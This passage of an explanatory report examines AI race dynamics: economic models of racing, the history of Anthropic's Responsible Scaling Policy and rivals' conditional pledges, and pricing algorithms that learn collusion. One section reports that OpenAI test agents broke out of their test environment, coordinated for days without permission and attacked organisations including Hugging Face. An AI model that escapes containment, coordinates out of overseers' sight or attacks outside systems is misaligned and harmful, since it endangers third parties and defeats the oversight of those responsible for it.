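AI companies build and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. During the delay, a company can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the secret racer has a lead that it will keep until a disaster.

The delay matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the same numbers as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can be sustained with delays of up to about four years at a hazard of 0.1, but only about eight months at a hazard of 0.06. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained with any delay. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

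The two models treat information differently, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the race is and can respond only by changing how much risk they take. In the later model, a company learns whether its rival is keeping to a shared pace and can retaliate if not. Transparency therefore seems likely to help when companies can use it to enforce a shared pace, but it may do harm when the leader only learns that a rival is catching up.

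Even a company with perfect information about a rival's progress could doubt that the rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers the possibility that a competitor is "crazy" and will never stop. If each company thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be rational, there is no equilibrium in which neither ever stops. But companies that have spent years describing one another as reckless may not think their rivals are likely enough to be rational.

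### How much a common rule might achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a scenario in which three companies go through a "takeoff period". This period begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three have at stake.

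Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they chose one speed together. The first is competition for a commercial prize. Going faster makes a company more likely to win, but someone wins at any speed, so the extra effort gains the industry nothing. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. When a company's faster research adds to the danger, all three companies stand to lose, but that company considers only its own loss.

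Gan measures these forces by the smallest reduction in the hazard that would persuade a company to delay for one more month. If the companies decided together, a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month would be enough, which just offsets the discount rate. A racing company requires 8.3 per cent. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of this and the contest for 7.5.

In one economic model, racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule binds every competitor at once, they take 69 months and the probability falls to about 6 per cent. This rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, so it doesn't account for the public's losses or the benefits customers would get from stronger AI models.

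| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% each | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% and its rivals respond | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Three companies race, each with 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 75% each | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
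| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, and governments may find it hard to keep that up for almost six years. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by no more than a year, nearly half the risk in the scenario remains even with perfect compliance.

Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because it brings only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the rule would. But Gan assumes that each of the three companies creates a third of the hazard, so one company acting alone could hardly have achieved much more. Its restraint still lowers the risk from 75 to 57 per cent, which is a large benefit from a single decision. Gan's race is therefore only partly structural by the test for structural risk.

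Rivals slow down somewhat in this case, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect when a company makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing a little if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up if it is smaller. A company that wants to lead by example therefore cannot be sure whether its rivals will slow down or speed up.

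Open publication would work better in theory. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, and each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain from speed. They would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that, in practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals also see what they publish. The model leaves out criminals who read the same publications.

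Safety audits can raise a company's safety effort, but they don't limit its speed. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026, and finds that it would not slow the race. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, racing companies would spend the remaining 75 per cent on capability research. The risk would still fall, but only to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if companies made the same safety effort under a common rule. Racing might not offset the benefit of audits this much, because the model leaves out revenue from serving customers during the race, so companies lose nothing by diverting computing power from them.

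### Where the numbers come from

All these figures depend on scenario assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces this figure. The model therefore shows how strong an incentive the prize would have to be for companies to race that fast despite so much danger, but not that the prize is why they race. They might race because their leaders think the danger is much smaller.

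With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, a common rule would still cut the risk to 3.8 per cent, but the relative importance of the two forces changes. Gan estimates the contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule by removing one force at a time, and the result depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap in the high-risk case and 44 per cent in the low-risk one. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, even the strongest contest does not reproduce the assumed speed. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, so they do not refute the scenario, but they suggest that many researchers would start from a lower number.

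The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress. If it made none, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's model even companies acting together would choose not to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh make the same optimistic assumption, since the safety threshold in their model always rises. Someone who believes that researchers can make AI safe only by experimenting on the most capable models could accept the mathematics of both papers and still oppose a slowdown.

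### Racing in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how about 340 people, grouped in pairs, behaved in a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced them by one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them by one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end.

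The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, far more than players usually earned in the rounds. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent did, and that players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

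The evidence for the response to the opponent was stronger. The effect of being ahead or behind, which gave the paper its title, was barely statistically significant in one version of the main analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

Every pair also faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people act less safely. The setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the game left out the hazard externality.

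In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 for the three Gemini models.

Players with similar averages behaved differently. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, but every game Claude Opus 5 played fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the people, but its moves, unlike theirs, depended little on what the opponent had just done.

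These rates depend heavily on the prompt, so they are poor measures of how safe each model is. In the models tested for this effect, describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. That model is small and old, so its errors are weak evidence about stronger ones, but they show that a plausible series of moves does not prove that a player understands the race.

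The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, and the models did not steadily become less safe as the number rose. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so this does not fairly test the claim that more competitors mean more danger. Nobody in either study ran a company, had investors or could negotiate with a rival.

### Demand for safe products

The race models assume that a company gains by being fast and loses by being careful. In ordinary markets, customers may also pay for care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs from such errors and can take business from the others. Competition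 generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

The prospect of taking business from rivals also drives the race in Gan's model, where companies win customers by arriving early. Which effect is stronger depends on what customers can see and who bears the harm when things go wrong. A travel agency soon hears about bad advice and its own reputation suffers, whereas a catastrophe may come without warning and harms everyone.

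Tsoy does not model catastrophic risks, and even for everyday errors the result is less favourable for suppliers of language models, such as frontier AI companies. A supplier's safety work benefits all the downstream businesses, but the supplier collects only part of that value in fees, so it may invest too little in safety. Market demand is therefore a good reason to expect more reliable chatbots, but only a weak reason to expect their makers to slow a dangerous race.

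### Can fear stop the race?

If the danger is great enough, companies may stop racing out of self-interest, as happens above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom into a model of the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If racing is likely to kill the winner too, a side that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, so the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

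*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan assumes that the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. A bigger catastrophe does not make anyone wait and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which companies deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because they would leave the prize for coming first intact.

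The two models differ mainly in whether restraint reduces the danger. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway, so a company that waits gives up the prize and still faces the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down lowers the shared risk at once, and its rival may slow down in turn. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, but Tan points out that this model describes players who have not yet started. Frontier AI companies have started, which favours Tan's model, but they can still watch one another and change speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's.

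In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know the hazard and agree about it, but real executives disagree and act on the danger they perceive. The most optimistic may keep racing when the true hazard is well above the upper cutoff. A pessimistic company in the lead could then slow progress at the frontier only until an optimistic rival caught up.

### Companies that differ and have other motives

The models mostly describe identical competitors with a single aim. Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same profit formula, Gan gives all three companies the same technology, and Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity between all teams. Real companies differ in how much money and computing power they have, what other income they have, and how much they would lose by coming second. A large company with a profitable older business might survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

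Some companies also say that they put safety before profit and hope to start a race to the top, in which their better practices push rivals to match them. If they mean it, they take into account some of the harm to outsiders that the models leave out, which makes restraint easier. But a mission can make a race worse. A company that believes only it can be trusted with powerful AI will regard a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. This is high enmity in the 2013 model, and it leads a team to take fewer precautions, even if its distrust of rivals began as concern for safety.

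## Company safety pledges under competition, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework from a frontier AI company. The company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise and gave the likely behaviour of its rivals as the main reason. The pledge is probably the best-documented real case of a company trying to bind itself during the AI race.

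### The promise to pause

The policy's if-then rules matched dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone produce a biological weapon, with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later. If a model was going to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

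Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the original policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This exception, in a footnote, meant the pledge held only as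 long as rivals were about as careful.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says its safety policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that the cost to the business was reasonable.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, but security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights became an industry-wide recommendation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was giving up the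 implied promise to pause even if rivals did not.

Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, which means it gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do rather than what they had done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an expectation alone can keep a race going even when both companies would prefer to slow down. Anthropic's claim that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe is more doubtful. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe considerably, though far less than a common rule would.

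Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement of the new version. It had hoped that governments would act once models became visibly dangerous, but political priorities had shifted to competitiveness and growth. It also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to implement alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

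An appendix to the new policy describes when rivals' behaviour would still oblige Anthropic to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard but will not necessarily delay.

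The appendix requires no delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation in the race models. The two duties to delay that it does impose depend on knowing how advanced rivals are. Companies hide much of their progress, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and not every revision loosened it. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which commits it to very little. Another revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, requires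 Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report. But it guarantees the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Clauses about rivals at other companies

Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said that their safeguards might depend on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would have to announce the reduction, judge that the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations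 for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Framework | Behaviour of rivals | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor makes catastrophe imminent | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and will lobby the US government |
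| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards openly, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No competitor is close, or all of them can show that risk is contained | Must delay until its own precautions are good enough |

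Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could produce the same result, but the default matters in practice because a company has to justify relaxing a standard and doesn't have to justify leaving it unchanged.

OpenAI's clause is the only one of these that sets a minimum level of protection, but the least careful developer determines that minimum. If OpenAI and the other companies stayed only slightly more protective than the least careful one, each could honour the clause while the whole industry became less safe.

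### Was it a broken promise?

Many people had understood the pause as binding. Some complained that Anthropic had made it look firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. Others argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

Anthropic cancelled its pledge to pause before it required a pause, and the company is not known to have trained a model that the old rules would have stopped, so in a narrow sense it did not break its word. But a pledge to pause is valuable mainly because other people can rely on it in advance. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, or a legislator who saw less need for a law because of it, had little reason to care whether the company broke the pledge or withdrew it.

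Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger because it is costly, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies the release would attract less attention. They came to view the rewrite more favorably because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because the alternatives looked worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but this would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger from other companies' models.

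They also list promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. Competition hardly explains why Anthropic did not make these promises, though it may explain why the company would not promise to stop.

Anthropic replaced the pause partly with the risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which are explicitly not hard commitments. The roadmap's early record is respectable. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside researchers Anthropic pays to find them. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, which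 Williams and Freund describe as a company grading its own homework.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Another possible explanation for the change, besides competition, is the difficulty of measuring risk. A promise to stop at a threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it, and Anthropic found this much harder than it expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model can pass such tests without being much help to someone building a weapon, so the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

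The threshold for automated AI research has been even more troublesome. Under the old policy, one threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

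Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. One way to meet it is with models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. The threshold would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult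 to operationalize".

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the confidential version of the report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models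 rather than what it had observed in current ones.

No company could easily use measurements like these to trigger an automatic halt. But uncertainty alone did not have to end the pledge. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which it could afford because they were reasonably cheap. The same caution at higher levels might have meant halting work, and most of what a company loses in a halt, it loses because rivals keep going. A company without rivals would lose some income during a halt but keep its customers and its position in the market.

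Competition and poor measurement also make each other worse. Williams and Freund note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A vague threshold makes it easier to hold off in good faith. Competition also limits what outsiders can check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

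Competition therefore probably explains the loss of the pause commitment better than measurement does, though measurement helps explain why Anthropic could not persuade governments and rivals to join it. This conclusion relies heavily on the account of the company itself, which has an interest in blaming its rivals rather than its own desire for revenue. Companies can also show restraint under competition. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. The company also delayed training its next model, and it had promised neither step in advance.

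### The race to the top

Anthropic also wanted other companies to copy the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a race to the top. The pressure on rivals comes mainly from competition for staff. Many new hires say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

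Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check the anecdote. The copying of safety frameworks is easier to check because it is on the public record. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and by March 2026 eleven other companies had done so. Some also adopted classifiers against biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier AI companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not those companies cared what recruits thought of them.

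Imitation of Anthropic was only one reason for this. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and some would presumably have written one whatever Anthropic had done. The measures that spread were also fairly easy to adopt, since a company can publish a framework or run a classifier and still release its next model on time. The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy was the promise to stop, and the clauses about rivals show that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were reluctant to make that promise unconditionally. By then, Anthropic's own exception was no stricter than theirs.

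Reputation could also spread weaker standards between companies. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will treat the rewrite as permission to drop their own commitments without adding anything like the risk reports. Recruits can also punish a company for its conduct. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly over what he saw as a race with OpenAI towards systems that may be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account of the danger but insisted that the company was trying its best.

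A race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He does not estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the better practices have outweighed the acceleration. The economic models suggest that the harm could be large, since close competition makes a leader cut its precautions.

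### The attack on Hugging Face and the earlier warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident in August, the same day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released a 91-page analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated for several days without permission.

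*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months beforehand, worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages. The employees, who remained anonymous, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

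杨 (2026) summarizes the report in Chinese in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* and includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers find. He acknowledged that its safety work had to improve faster and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. The slowdown was partial, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, eight days after publishing its account of the attack.

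The exchange resembles what happened at Boeing, where employees also spotted a problem but their warnings reached only colleagues with a schedule to keep. It is some of the most direct evidence that a release date outweighed a safety concern at a frontier AI company, but a release date is only indirect evidence of competitive pressure. Joshua Saxe, a security executive quoted in the Times report, did link the problem to competition. He described OpenAI's security as what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its systems. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff were already raising security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The commercial race became far more intense after that launch, so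 it cannot have created the problem, though it may well have kept OpenAI from fixing it.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames a greedy company and a passive government, and wants OpenAI to replace its management. But new managers might behave the same way under the same pressure. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests, which suggests that the problem goes beyond one set of executives. The cause could be the shared pressure to test and release quickly, or that no company yet has reliable methods for containing such capable models. OpenAI still had the most incidents of this kind, and some of the most worrying, in much the same market, so its own choices probably mattered too, unless it ran more tests or disclosed more of what went wrong.

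## Pricing algorithms and personal AI agents

At Boeing and OpenAI, employees warned of a danger, but the companies put the schedule first. Pricing software can do harm even when no one ignores a warning. Each seller tells its program to earn as much as it can, each program does so, and customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed. This can happen without the sellers agreeing on anything or even knowing how the other programs work.

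In this case, customers lose out, and they had no say in the choice of software. When people use AI agents to share a calendar or a budget, they can lose out themselves, as in other collective action problems.

### How a program learns to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs compete over many rounds in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. They could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, which is the price sellers would settle on if each considered only the current round.

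A small example shows how this can happen. Two sellers of the same product each choose a high or a low price every day. The table gives one seller's daily profit.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 10 | 2 |
| Seller charges low | 14 | 5 |

On any single day, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. Both sellers therefore charge the low price and earn 5 each, although they could each earn 10.

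Repetition changes this, because a seller's price today can affect the rival's price tomorrow. Suppose each seller values tomorrow's profit at 90 per cent of today's, and both follow one rule: charge the high price if yesterday's two prices were the same, and the low price if they differed. A seller who undercuts gains 4 on the first day. The next day both charge the low price, so the seller earns 5 instead of 10, a loss worth 4.5 on the first day. On the third day both return to the high price, so undercutting has cost the seller 0.5 overall. Refusing to take part in the punishment also loses money, since a seller who charges the high price on the second day earns 2 instead of 5 and prolongs the low prices.

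A Q-learning program can arrive at such a rule without anyone writing it. It keeps a table with an entry for each price in each situation, where the situation is yesterday's pair of prices. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries another at random. It then corrects the entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (today's profit + 0.9 × best entry in the new situation)

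The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one day's experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the entry for undercutting is 105, which is too high. The program undercuts and earns 14. It is now in the situation where prices differed, and the best entry there is 95. The day's experience implies a value of 14 + 0.9 × 95 = 99.5, so the entry falls to 104.45. More such days move it toward 99.5, and once it drops below 100, the entry for charging high, the program stops undercutting. Against a rival that never punished undercutting, the program would have learned to undercut every day.

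Low prices can also last in this example. If both programs always charge the low price, the entry for the low price is 50 and the entry for raising the price alone is 47, so neither program changes its price. Theory allows both outcomes, so simulations were needed to find out which one the programs reach. Calvano and colleagues found that high prices prevailed, sustained by a limited phase of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. They got the same result when they varied the number of sellers, gave the sellers different costs or demand, and added uncertainty.

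The punishment matters because a high price alone might only mean that the programs had learned badly. Programs that cut their prices after a rival undercuts them, and later raise them again, are behaving like members of a cartel.

The main objection is that the programs learn too slowly. Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take several centuries for a shop that changes its prices daily. *Artificial Collusion*, a detailed analysis of the method, concludes that it can learn collusion only on timescales that are irrelevant to a company's goals. The analysis also objects that the simulations commit every competitor to the same algorithm, whereas real sellers choose their software separately and can replace it when it loses money. These objections seriously weaken the simulations as a forecast, but the mechanism could still work in any program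 that learns faster.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used public price records from the German Market Transparency Unit for Fuels to study what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

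Companies rarely reveal how they set prices, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software. They looked for abrupt, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of the shifts they found happened around the time the software spread.

Stations might also have adopted the software because they expected local conditions to change, which would make the effects of those changes look like effects of the software. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations. A headquarters decides for the whole country, so its choice should depend little on events in one town.

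Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In an early working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the average increase in markets with competition at 9 per cent. In two-station markets, margins did not change when one station adopted and rose by 28 per cent when both did.

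Better demand forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that adopted the software when their rivals did not.

The inference about adoption could still be wrong in some cases, because a new brand-wide pricing policy would also come from headquarters and could change a station's behaviour in the same way. Higher margins also don't prove that programs learned to punish each other. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted a pricing algorithm developed by an outside company, a2i Systems. If two neighbours used the same product, its design could have softened competition between them without either program learning anything about the other. Assad and colleagues knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

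The two-station markets are an odd case under the test for structural risk, because one actor could have made a large difference. If one station had given up the software, the whole increase would apparently have disappeared. But that station would have lost its own higher margin, and nothing in the market would have rewarded it.

### Language models as pricing agents

Language models may avoid the long training that Q-learning needs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that developers have already trained these models on broad data, and that a seller can instruct them in ordinary language and use them in many markets.

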